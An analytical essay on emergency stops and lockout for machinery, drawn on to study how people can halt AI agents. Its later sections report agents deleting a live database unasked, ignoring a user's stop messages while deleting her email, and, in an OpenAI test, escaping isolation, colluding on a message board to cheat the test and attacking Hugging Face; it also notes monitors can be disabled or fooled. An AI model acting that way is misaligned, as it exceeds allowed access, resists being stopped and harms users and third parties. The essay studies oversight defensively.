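The capstan stop uses a valve to block the flow of oil, so it doesn't suit the main winches in this fleet, which are usually driven by a shaft from the boat's engine. In *Preventing fatal winch entanglements in the US southern shrimp fleet* (2016), Lincoln, Woodward and colleagues describe guards that NIOSH designed for these winches instead. Guards are practical here because the cables run onto the drums from a more predictable direction than the lines on a purse seiner. Teske, Victoroff and Bach, in *Preventing Fishing Fatalities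 Through Design*, favour guards because they don't rely on training and procedures alone to protect people.

Shrimp boats also have a small electric winch for a sampling net, and NIOSH built an "auxiliary stop" for it. A person caught in the winch can trigger the stop by striking a bar on the frame, anywhere along its length, with a force of 44 newtons, less than a third of what the bottom bar on a wood chipper needs. The bar is at knee height, so someone with both hands caught might still be able to hit it. The stop cuts the motor's power but doesn't brake the drum, so the drum takes some time to stop turning. NIOSH tested it on three boats. The circuit worked as intended, but some of the switches seemed to fail intermittently, perhaps because of the salt water.

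*Workplace Injuries Caused by Commercial Fishing Winches*, by Victoroff, Case and colleagues, counts 125 nonfatal injuries in Alaska from January 2000 to November 2020. The count comes from claims to a state fund that pays for fishermen's treatment when other cover falls short, so the real number was probably higher. The injuries ranged from bruises to amputations, of which there were 22.

| Type of winch | Injuries |
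|---|---|
| Anchor winch | 58 |
| Deck winch | 36 |
| Boat trailer winch | 10 |
| Other | 10 |
| Not stated | 11 |

Anchor winches caused just over half of the injuries for which the winch type was known, which surprised the researchers. The stop could in theory work on any hydraulic winch, but its designers intended it for deck winches on purse seiners. Those winches caused 34 of the 125 injuries, so a perfect stop on every one of them would have prevented only about a quarter of the total.

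These figures also show that the early trials could reveal little. Thirty-four injuries in about 21 years is 1.6 a year. The Anchorage Daily News puts the purse seine fleet in Alaska and the Northwest at about 1,500 boats, so there was roughly one recorded injury a year for every 900 boats. At that rate, three boats over three seasons would be expected to have 0.01 injuries. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, there would most likely be no entanglements.

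### Why so few boats have one

The stop has been on sale since about 2007, but few owners have bought it. *Barriers and Facilitators to Adoption of Winch Safety Equipment* (Victoroff and Teske, 2025) cites a 2017 dockside survey in Kodiak, Alaska, in which about 2% of purse seiners had one. The Anchorage Daily News reports 50 to 60 stops in the fleet of 1,500, or 3% to 4%.

Sources disagree about whether new winches come with the emergency stop as standard. The Anchorage Daily News reported in 2018 that all three major manufacturers in the Northwest included it. But Desroches, reporting for the Kodiak radio station KMXT, found one of them selling it as an option that added about $3,000 to an $18,000 winch. Victoroff and Teske still say manufacturers could consider making it standard, which suggests that it often isn't.

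Victoroff and Teske interviewed 19 people between 2019 and 2021, ten from the purse seine fishery and nine from the shrimp fleet. Seventeen considered the winch a major hazard, and eight knew someone a winch had maimed or killed, so ignorance of the danger was not the main obstacle.

Cost was the obstacle mentioned most often. Fitting a stop to an older winch costs about $3,800, according to the Anchorage Daily News, and owners weighed that against spending on refrigeration, rigging and the life rafts that the Coast Guard inspects. Installation was also complicated because it involved custom-bent hydraulic pipes and parts spread around the boat. Some captains tried to prevent injuries by letting only experienced crew run the winch or by running it themselves.

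A few purse seine fishermen doubted that a caught person could reach the button. One knew a man whose rain gear had caught in the winch from behind, and wasn't sure the man could have turned round to press it. Another thought a winch with the stop was only "slightly more safe". Both eventually installed the stop, the second after he won a kit in a raffle and a programme paid for the installation.

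A rough calculation helps explain the owners' reluctance. Fitting 900 boats at $3,800 each would cost about $3.4 million. With one recorded injury per 900 boats a year, stops that lasted 20 years and prevented every injury would cost about $170,000 per injury prevented. That is a low price for preventing an amputation or a death, but a high one for preventing a bruise. The true figure could be lower because many injuries never reach the fund, or higher because the stop cannot prevent them all. Each owner would also have to pay immediately for protection against an injury that is unlikely in any given year.

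Subsidies seem to work best when they cover the full cost. Some fishermen hesitated when offered a partial rebate, but both owners whose installation the programme paid for went ahead, according to one of the people who ran it. Two owners are too few to predict what a larger scheme would achieve.

### Why there is no injury rate to compare

Low uptake also makes it hard to find out how well the stop works. Victoroff and colleagues found 19 accidents with purse seine deck winches after the stop went on sale, but couldn't tell from the claims whether any of those winches had one. Even finding that none did would be weak evidence that the stop works. If 2% to 4% of boats had a stop and it made no difference, that result would still occur between about half and two-thirds of the time.

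A randomised trial would also probably record too few injuries to be conclusive. Even with 750 boats in each group and a stop that prevented 60% of injuries, there would be about four recorded injuries over five years in the group without the stop and one or two in the group with it. The Alaskan fund could at least ask every claimant whether the winch had a stop and whether anyone pressed it. This would cost almost nothing, and the answers would become more informative as more boats installed stops.

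Researchers could much more easily settle the fishermen's doubt about reaching the button. They could mount the button on a slow, weak winch and attach a volunteer's sleeve to the drum with a strap that tears away at a low force. Then they could pull the volunteer without warning from the front, the side and behind, and record how far the drum turned before the volunteer stopped it.

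## Maintenance, cleaning and clearing jams

About half of the American workers killed in running machinery are repairing, cleaning, adjusting or unjamming it. Emergency stops are poorly suited to this work because the worker has often opened a guard and put a hand or their whole body inside the machine, while the button is on the outside. The machine may also be still, so the worker has no reason to press the button until it starts, and by then they are already within reach of the moving parts.

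### Deaths and injuries by task

Etherton, in *Safety-related Machine Controls for Maintenance Risk Reduction*, divides the deaths of US workers caught in machines in 1997 into 48% during maintenance and 45% during operation. The figures come from Windau (1998), in *Worker Fatalities from being Caught in Machinery*, who counted 189 deaths that year:

| Task | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the machine | 85 | 45% |
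| General or unspecified repair or maintenance | 37 | 20% |
| Unjamming | 19 | 10% |
| Cleaning | 14 | 7% |
| Adjusting | 8 | 4% |
| Reaching or stepping over the machine | 7 | 4% |
| Inspecting or checking | 5 | 3% |
| Other | 14 | 7% |

The 48% figure includes seven workers who were reaching or stepping over a machine, which may not have been maintenance. Without them the share is 44%, so the two kinds of work caused about the same number of deaths.

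The split was similar in 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal occupational injuries* lists 93 workers who died when they were caught in running machinery, 47 of them during maintenance or cleaning and 38 during regular operation. In manufacturing alone, the figures were 21 and 18.

Maintenance is probably much more dangerous per hour than operation. If workers spent a tenth of their time at machines on maintenance and the rest on operation, maintenance was about 11 times as deadly per hour in 2021. The death counts don't include hours worked, so the real ratio is unknown. Operation would be more dangerous per hour only if workers spent more than half their machine time on maintenance.

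Robots kill very few people during normal operation. *A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines* (Hoshi and Sugimoto, 2015) lists 23 robot-related deaths in Japan from 2000 to 2009. Two happened during normal operation, three during maintenance of robots or nearby equipment, and 18 while a worker was troubleshooting a live machine.

Accident statistics that attribute a large share to "operation" may include many people who were clearing jams. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 robot accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 and classed 46% under operation, 43% under maintenance and 11% under installation or preparation. They explain that the operation accidents involved abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. The Japanese count would probably have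 classed many of these as troubleshooting.

The people injured are often operators rather than maintenance staff. At two Swedish vehicle plants described in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Moving Parts of Machines*, automated machines injured 15 in every 1,000 operators a year but only 6 in every 1,000 maintenance workers. Operators there had to deal with most jams themselves. In plants that bar operators from the machining area, maintenance workers have more of the accidents.

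### Unexpected starts

*Accident risk and safety protection in automated production* (Backström, 1996) gives three conditions for an injury by an automated machine: a person is in the space where the machine moves, the machine is moving, and no safety device prevents either. Someone who stops the machine before climbing in removes the second condition, but only while the machine stays still.

The "unexpected start" of a machine part caused the injury in 84% of 177 Swedish accidents with automated machinery, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. Most studies find that between a third and two-thirds of such accidents happen while somebody is correcting a disturbance in production.

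A technical failure directly caused the harmful movement in only about a tenth of these accidents, for example when a machine moved although its control was in the stop position. In the rest, the machine worked as designed but moved when the worker did not expect it. Technical problems contributed to 75% to 85% of the accidents, but mostly by giving someone a reason to enter the danger area.

*The Technical Genesis of Machine Failures Leading to Occupational Accidents* found that in nearly a third of 76 investigated accidents, a workpiece stuck or sat crookedly, the machine stopped, and someone was injured while freeing or straightening the piece. Many of these interventions were avoidable. In 17 of 28 Swedish accidents where investigators traced the technical problem, the fault had been present for some time. Unlike an emergency stop, repairing a recurring fault reduces how often workers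 have to reach into the machine.

Once the machine starts, a worker usually has too little time to press the emergency stop. If a hand is 5 cm from a clamp that closes at 50 cm a second, the clamp reaches it in 0.1 seconds. That is half the fastest average time in the reaction experiments, and a worker with both hands in the machine would also need time to reach for the button.

The layout of automated lines makes this worse. Hoshi and Sugimoto point out that many designers assume nobody will enter the line. Workers who enter have to squeeze through in awkward postures, have nowhere to retreat, and cannot be seen from the control panel. Some cannot find the emergency stop when they need it.

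### Why a stationary machine looks safe

Sugimoto and Kawaguchi's five reasons for a robot to stand still, which Helander and Karwan reproduce, matter most to someone about to reach in. Each implies a different way for the robot to start again:

| Why the robot is still | What could make it move |
|---|---|
| Someone pressed the emergency stop | Someone resets it and gives a start command |
| Someone paused it | Someone ends the pause |
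| It broke down | The fault clears, or a repair frees the arm |
| Its program is waiting for a condition | The condition is met |
| It has finished its work | The next job arrives |

In the last three rows, the robot may move without anyone touching a control. The situation in the fourth row is especially dangerous because the worker may trigger the movement. If the program is waiting for a sensor to detect a part, straightening the part can start the arm while the worker's hand is still on the part.

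A robot that is waiting looks the same as one that has finished, so people judge by how long it has been still. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which a robot dropped a part under its arm and paused for up to four seconds. Subjects rated the danger of picking the part up. They judged it completely safe when the pause lasted three or four seconds, however fast the arm had been moving. Nagamachi thought even those pauses would be unsafe in real life. Workers may be more cautious than students in a laboratory, but they can't tell from a four-second pause when the robot will move next.

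Experience can make the mistake worse. At the factory Helander and Karwan visited, operators cleaned the robot's welding tip, close to the arm, about 30 times a day, or roughly 7,500 times in a working year. If the arm started unexpectedly during one cleaning in 100,000, a typical operator would go 13 years without seeing it happen and would have good reason to think the job was safe. Among 100 such operators, an unexpected start would happen seven or eight times a year.

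Indicator lamps could show workers what state a machine is in, but their colours are inconsistent. In a 2011 Japan Machinery Federation survey cited by Hoshi and Sugimoto, green was the most common colour for a machine in normal operation, at 60% of answers, but 14% said green meant the machine had stopped. White meant running in 24% of answers and stopped in 16%. A worker who changes factories could confidently misread the lamp. Even a consistent "stopped" lamp would not help much unless it distinguished a machine that is waiting for a signal from one that cannot start.

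### How the machine starts again

Three sequences account for many of the accidents. The table compares what an emergency stop and lockout can do about each.

| What moves the machine | Stop pressed before the work | Stop pressed after the movement begins | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person restarts it | Helps until someone resets it | Usually too late to prevent injury, may limit it | Prevents the start |
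| Clearing a jam sets off a waiting cycle | Helps if it blocks that movement | Usually too late | Prevents the start |
| Stored pressure or weight moves a part | Little help | Little help | Works only if the worker also releases or blocks the stored energy |

Someone may start a machine while another person is cleaning it. *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2008) reproduces an accident report about a man who was cleaning the inside of an industrial blender when a supervisor switched it on from a remote panel. The supervisor could not see the man from there, and assumed that a small switch on the blender was open and would keep it from running.

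If the man had pressed an emergency stop beside the blender's opening, the supervisor should not have been able to start it from the remote panel. He would have had to walk over to find out why, and would probably have seen the man. An emergency stop on the remote panel would have protected the man much less, because the supervisor could have reset it without leaving his place. Once the blades began to turn, somebody would have had to hear the man and understand what was happening before pressing the stop.

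In *Mechanisms Analysis for Fatal Accident Types Caused by Multiple Processes*, Won, Jeong and colleagues (2022) studied Korean accidents in which one firm's work interfered with another's. From 2016 to 2020, 107 people died in such accidents after being caught in machinery. In one, the main contractor's operator decided that an inspection was over and started the machine while a subcontractor's worker was still inside. In another, the main contractor's machinery suddenly started during a subcontractor's maintenance work.

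Won and colleagues recommend better communication about when work is finished, and separate times for inspecting a machine and running it. Both would help, but the operator in the first case believed the inspection was finished. A lock would have stopped the operator from acting on that belief. A latched emergency stop would have too, if the operator had taken it as a warning rather than as something left over from the inspection.

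A third Korean case shows a limit of lockout. A worker was replacing a sensor on top of an injection moulding machine when somebody moved an overhead crane. The worker was caught between pieces of equipment and died. Locking off the moulding machine would not have stopped the crane. Lockout has to cover every machine that can reach the worker, so someone has to identify those machines beforehand.

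The reported share of accidents in which someone else started the machine varies between studies. In Chinniah's Quebec series, another worker unknowingly started the machine in 13% of the accidents. Lee and colleagues give "random operation by others" as the direct cause of 13 of the 369 Korean robot accidents, or 4%. They attribute another 148 to people entering dangerous places, and someone else may have started the robot in some of those too. The share might also really be lower for robots, since they can restart by themselves.

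When a machine jams, its controls may keep signalling for the interrupted movement, so clearing the jam can start the machine. In one of the two common Swedish accident sequences, the worker freed the part, which slid into its correct position and triggered an automatic start signal. In the other, the machine moved before the worker had finished, or moved faster or with more force than expected.

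Etherton describes the death of a 44-year-old repairman who had removed a jammed piece of metal from a punch press. He then took off a cover plate without cutting the power, locking the press off or blocking it. The press made a stroke, and a piece of metal broke off and hit him in the chest. Nobody knows what started the stroke. If the press was drawing on its power supply, lockout would have prevented the death, because it doesn't depend on identifying the dangerous signal. Pressing an emergency stop before he began would probably have prevented it too. Pressing one after the stroke began could not have prevented it, as with presses generally.

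A worker who presses the emergency stop before working on a machine has to leave it pressed until they are clear, because an old or badly wired machine may restart when the stop is released if the start signal is still active.

Stored energy can move a part even after the electricity is off. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists a build-up of air pressure among the reasons protective equipment fails. Suppose a jam is holding back a piston 10 cm across, with air at 6 bar behind it. The air pushes with about 4,700 newtons, the weight of 480 kg. When the worker frees the jam, a 10 kg part could move 10 cm within a few hundredths of a second.

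An emergency stop that works by closing valves may trap compressed air in the machine. Pressing it after the piston moves does nothing, since the movement is over. A padlock on the electrical switch doesn't help either. The worker has to let the air out or block the piston, and then check that it cannot move.

### Why pressing the stop is not lockout

The US lockout rule makes these checks part of the procedure. OSHA (1989) issued the rule for work in which machinery could start or release stored energy. It requires locks on equipment that can take them, unless the employer can show that warning tags protect workers fully. As Etherton sets out, a worker has to:

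1. find out what kinds of energy the machine uses and how to control them
2. shut the machine down in the normal way
3. disconnect it from each energy source
4. put a lock on each disconnecting device
5. release or restrain any stored energy
6. test that the machine really is dead

Pressing an emergency stop does roughly the second step and only part of the third. It normally leaves the supply side of the electrical cabinet live, so it doesn't protect an electrician who touches a conductor upstream of the contactor it opens. Electric current caused 26% of the 624 deaths that Bulzacchelli and colleagues studied.

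The lock also controls who can restart the machine. In group work, each person attaches their own lock, and the power stays off until everyone has removed theirs. An emergency stop has no such safeguard. If ten people work near a machine and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly resetting the stop during any repair, 200 repairs a year would lead to an average of two wrong resets a year. ISO's rules would still require a separate start command, but people usually reset the stop in order to start the machine.

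Bulzacchelli and colleagues report a NIOSH review of 152 deaths that lockout might have prevented. In 82%, nobody had cut off, blocked or released the energy. In 11%, somebody had cut it off but not locked or tagged it, and in 7% nobody had checked that it was off. Many of the workers in the first group would probably have lived if they had pressed an emergency stop before reaching in, but people who rely on one can still die the way those in the second group did. Like other accident records, these percentages cannot show how much safer the button makes the work.

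Etherton suggests a compromise for long conveyors, where the main switch may be far away. The line would have reliable emergency stops that a worker can lock in the pressed position, and a display would show which one is active. The lock would prevent a colleague from resetting the button, but it would not release stored energy, and the worker would still depend on the control circuit.

### Did the US lockout rule reduce deaths?

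OSHA's lockout rule took effect in January 1990. The agency estimated that lockout would prevent 85% of deaths from hazardous energy. *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2007) tested this with death rates from 1980 to 2001. It compared machinery deaths in manufacturing, which the rule covers, with two groups the rule should not have affected: machinery deaths in construction, and deaths from other causes in manufacturing.

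| Average yearly change in the death rate | 1980–1989 | 1990–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery deaths, manufacturing | +0.15% | −4.59% |
| Machinery deaths, construction | −1.08% | −4.53% |
| Other deaths, manufacturing | −2.93% | −2.71% |

Machinery deaths in construction, which the rule excluded, fell just as fast after 1990 as those in the first row. Something other than the rule was probably making machines less deadly in both industries.

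The researchers then adjusted for the long-term trend, the size of the economy, overtime, and workers' age, sex and education. The rule's estimated effect was an increase of 0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time production workers, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 0.14 to an increase of 0.25. The central estimate equals seven extra deaths a year, which could easily be due to chance. The most favourable end of the interval equals about 20 fewer deaths a year.

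If OSHA had been right, there would have been 64 to 113 fewer. Bulzacchelli and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 50% to 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The confidence interval suggests the data were more informative than that if the model is right, but the interval is based on only 22 yearly figures.

The death codes do not show which accidents lockout could have prevented, so the researchers had to use all machinery deaths. Earlier research estimated that lockout could have prevented 43% to 76% of such deaths. Because the total also includes deaths that lockout could not have prevented, a modest benefit could be hard to detect.

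The result also concerns the legal requirement to lock machines out, not the practice itself. The two differ because some employers had been locking machines out since the 1970s, and others ignored the rule after 1990. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2016) reports that lockout is consistently among the standards OSHA cites most often in manufacturing. These citations show that violations are common, but not what share of jobs they occur on.

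In the 2008 study, nobody had attempted lockout in 60% of fatal accidents before 1990 and 57% afterwards. This small difference doesn't confirm that the rule changed little, because accident reports leave out any workers whom lockout saved. Only a fall in the number of deaths could show the benefit.

Chinniah's figure of 6.4% for failed lockout attempts comes from the same study. The share rises to 8.6% after excluding the 26% of accidents whose reports were too vague to classify.

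OSHA's own review was more favourable. According to EHS Today's *Groups* (2000), it credited the rule with 20% to 55% fewer deaths from unexpected machine activation in the car and steel industries. This evidence is weak, as Bulzacchelli and colleagues explain, because the car industry study covered only the years after the rule, and the steel study reported lockout deaths only as a share of all deaths, which can fall because other deaths rise.

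The main argument for lockout is therefore that a machine with no energy cannot move. There is only weak evidence that requiring lockout by law makes enough people do it. According to OSHA figures quoted by Krisberg (2016), lockout failures still accounted for 9% of manufacturing deaths from 2003 to 2013.

### Work that needs a live machine

Some jobs cannot be done with the power off. A technician has to see a fault happen to trace it, and Windau notes that certain machines must be running for workers to lubricate or adjust them properly. Troubleshooting, testing and inspecting accounted for 10% of the fatal accidents in the 2008 study.

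Other jobs can be done with the power off but happen so often that people won't lock out each time. If it took five minutes to lock out the welding robot and restart it, 30 cleanings a day would take two and a half hours. OSHA's rule exempts minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and part of production, as long as the employer provides other effective protection. Lockout protects workers by keeping the line from restarting until the last one is out. Hoshi and Sugimoto write that it has not taken hold in Japan, probably because of this delay, which a lost key can prolong.

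An interlocked door is the usual alternative for quick jobs, but it protects people only if the employer keeps it working. Manufacturing Dive reports that running machinery killed a supervisor at a GE Appliances factory in Alabama in July 2024, and that OSHA found the company had let workers bypass the machines' safety doors.

When someone has to be inside a machine with the power on, the main protections left are low speed, which gives them longer to react, and a handheld hold-to-run control or enabling switch. That control should be the only one that can start the machine, because otherwise a colleague at the main panel could restart it at full speed.

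Quebec's rules allow such work only under these restrictions, but they set no specific limits on speed or force. *Working Safely in the Hazardous Zones of Industrial Machines* (2017), a study by Quebec's occupational safety institute, IRSST, reports observations of 16 jobs at nine companies. Most of the machines ran at or below the speeds that standards recommend, but workers did some of the maintenance and repair at full production speed. They did not always use a hold-to-run control, and some of the machines had not been designed to meet the rule. When a machine runs at full speed without a hold-to-run control, the worker has no time to press an emergency stop and no handheld way to stop the machine.

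## What the evidence implies for stops that a person triggers on an AI system

The evidence from machines suggests that a person with a stop button will rarely prevent harm that an AI system does in seconds. The button can limit harm that builds up over minutes or weeks, if somebody notices the harm and the stop works without the system's cooperation. This is an inference, because the people who described the incidents below did not set out to compare them with machinery, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly people stop an AI system that is doing damage.

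### The stop in the EU's AI Act

European law is already based on the assumption that such a stop is useful. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some software for hiring and biometric identification. Paragraph 4(e) requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

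Stopping can leave software in an unsafe state, just as losing power can make a walking robot fall over. If an AI system stops halfway through a bank transfer, it may have taken the money from one account without paying it into the other. A safe stop would have to complete the transfer or reverse it.

Article 14 sets no limit on how long a stop may take or how much the system may do in the meantime. To help overseers notice problems, it requires that they be able to monitor the system for anomalies and that they stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article also describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, which is close to ISO's view of the emergency stop as a backup.

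*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that there is no evidence that human oversight works. The objection is reasonable if it means that nobody has shown how often oversight works on the systems the Act covers. It is too sweeping as a general claim about people stopping machines, since the captain of the Norisle probably saved a crewman from serious injury by pressing a button.

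The stop requirement does not apply yet. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

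The Commission has to add matching requirements for AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery rules, also by 2 August 2028. A factory robot could then need both an ordinary emergency stop and a way to interrupt the AI that controls it. Most agents that write code or sort email will probably fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would do little about incidents like the recent ones below.

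### Harm in seconds and minutes

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task step by step on its own. *Gone in 9 seconds*, an article from the Australian Computer Society, cites the firm's founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying the deletion took nine seconds. The agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the hosting company's system did not require confirmation.

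Nine seconds is much longer than a saw cut takes. A person with a hand on the stop could press it in under a second, but would first have to read the agent's command and realise that it concerned the live database. Once the agent had sent the command, stopping the agent would not have stopped the deletion, which was running on the hosting company's computers.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, noticed an AI agent deleting her email but failed to stop it by messaging it. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it to stop in three further messages, the last at 6:03, but it kept issuing commands to delete email.

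Yue then ran to the computer running the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she ended all the processes on that machine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also relies on her account.

From her phone, Yue could only send the agent messages, which would not stop it unless it acted on them. An emergency stop on a machine opens a circuit whatever the machine is doing. The stop that worked was out of Yue's reach, just as the control lever was out of reach for fishermen caught in a capstan winch. She would not have had to run to that stop if her phone had had a button that ended the agent's processes directly.

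Her original instruction to wait for approval was no more dependable. It had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction in the process. Like the operators who had cleaned the welding robot thousands of times, she had a reason to trust something that had worked before but could still fail.

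The trading firm Knight Capital had much longer to act. In August 2012 its order router, which was conventional software rather than AI, began sending orders without recognising that it had already filled them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and that Knight lost over $460 million.

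Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a related error in the hour and a half before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in one account. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

The staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. One attempted repair spread the fault from one server to the other seven. For the timing condition, most of the delay came between people noticing that something was wrong and cutting the router off.

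Stopping the orders also left Knight with the positions they had already created. It had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of 74 others than it had bought. These positions could keep losing money after the router stopped, much as a blade can keep cutting during run-down.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

People had weeks to act before the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws when agents got out of their isolated test environment and attacked the site. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unapproved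 message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and agents getting internet access they should not have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff link it to the test and advise that stopping the run is not required |
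| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Staff resume the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents and begins to contain them |

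Staff could have stopped the run on 27 June, 23 days before the first containment measures, but it is less clear that this would have prevented the break-in. When they took the service offline in July, the activity resumed by a different route within about a day of the restart. They had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the incident managers had not understood how important the agents' messages were. Etherton's warning that safeguards must be back in place before a machine restarts applies here too.

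Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, but Hugging Face could only protect its own systems. OpenAI had the means to stop the agents. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling the stolen login credentials it had found, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

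Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The outside inquiry covered only the agents' conduct, not the safeguards or the response, so the evidence about OpenAI staff's decisions comes from the company itself.

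### How much an agent does before the stop

A simple calculation shows how the delays add up. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and starts doing something harmful at a random moment. Its supervisor looks at it every five minutes. After seeing the problem, the supervisor needs one minute to understand it and decide to act, and another half a minute to get to the control. Then:

Actions before the stop = actions per minute × (wait for the next look + deciding + reaching)

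The average wait is half the interval, or 2.5 minutes, so the agent takes 20 × (2.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 80 actions on average before it stops. If the trouble starts just after a look, it takes 130.

| Arrangement | Actions on average | Most actions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor looks every five minutes | 80 | 130 |
| Same, with the stop at hand | 70 | 120 |
| Supervisor looks every minute | 40 | 50 |
| Supervisor watches all the time | 30 | 30 |
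| Supervisor looks every five minutes and misses the problem half the time | 180 | no limit |
| Agent pauses after 50 actions until the supervisor's next look | 25 | 50 |

Putting the stop within reach saves only 10 actions, while missing the problem at every other look adds 100. The budget of 50 actions gives the lowest average because the agent pauses whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. This works like a hold-to-run control with a long delay, but it would leave this agent idle half the time.

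The number of actions completed before the stop matters most when the harm accumulates. If each action deletes one email, stopping after 80 still saves the rest of a large inbox. But if the third action deletes a company's database, none of the arrangements in the table would stop the system in time.

Even a slow stop would have helped at Knight, because the harm accumulated as the software traded. The router made about 89,000 trades a minute, but if staff had disconnected it after five minutes, they would have prevented about 89% of the trades. If losses grew in proportion to trades, the stop would have cut Knight's loss from $460 million to about $51 million.

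### Where machinery is a useful guide

People supervising AI agents usually have other work to do. The experiments with robots and mining machines suggest that this makes them slower to notice trouble, although the delays in those experiments were seconds at most. ACS reports that in a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 technology managers, roughly 86% thought the manual oversight agents needed outweighed the efficiency they gained. The figure may be too high because Rubrik sells security products, but people are unlikely to watch an agent constantly if watching takes as long as doing the work themselves.

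Signal detection theory also applies to stopping AI agents. Agents do many odd but harmless things, so a supervisor who stopped the agent every time would get little done. As agents become more reliable, supervisors will want stronger evidence before they intervene, as with robots. The advice on 27 June not to stop the run may partly reflect this, though OpenAI does not explain the advice.

Routine use could help, as it did with the winch on the Lake Bay. For example, people could use an agent's stop whenever they wanted to change its instructions. Yue might then have discovered on an ordinary day that messages from her phone could not stop the agent.

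The strongest lesson from machinery is to use automatic stops where harm happens quickly. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could halt the orders. If the positions grew steadily to their final total of about $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million within the first second. No supervisor watching a screen could have reacted that quickly. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

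Automatic monitoring of AI agents has some of the same weaknesses as automatic stops on machines. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied, and agents or people could disable or fool them. A monitor that often halts harmless work would also give people a reason to switch it off, as false trips do on saws and presses.

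Testing an AI system can require people to remove safeguards, much as maintaining a machine can require them to open a guard. OpenAI ran its security tests without some of the safeguards on its public products, to measure what the models could do. It believes the safeguards on those products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, the tests needed some other protection while those safeguards were off, such as a lower cap on the number of agents or a person whose only job was to watch them.

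### Where software differs from a machine

Software can wait as long as necessary before its next step, whereas a press cannot always stop in mid-stroke. A person can therefore approve or refuse a dangerous action by the software without reacting quickly. Article 14 already requires something like this for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt.

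Approval works only if people read what they approve. If a system takes 20 actions a minute, a supervisor who has to approve every one has three seconds for each. Most people would probably start approving them without reading them. Asking only about actions that are hard to reverse makes more sense, but somebody has to identify those actions beforehand and will sometimes get it wrong.

Pausing an AI agent can also do little harm, which should make people more willing to do it. Suppose one alert in 200 is serious and a needless stop does a hundredth as much harm as a missed emergency. The formula from the robot studies then gives a β of about 2, so people should stop the agent when the evidence is at least twice as likely to come from a serious problem as from a harmless one. If the agent can save its progress and resume, the harm from a needless stop might be ten times smaller. β then falls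 to 0.2, and people should stop the agent on much weaker evidence.

Unlike a crushed hand, some digital harm can be undone. PocketOS at first had no usable backup less than three months old, but its hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already undo deletions made on Railway's website for 48 hours, but not deletions made through the route the agent used. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to all deletions.

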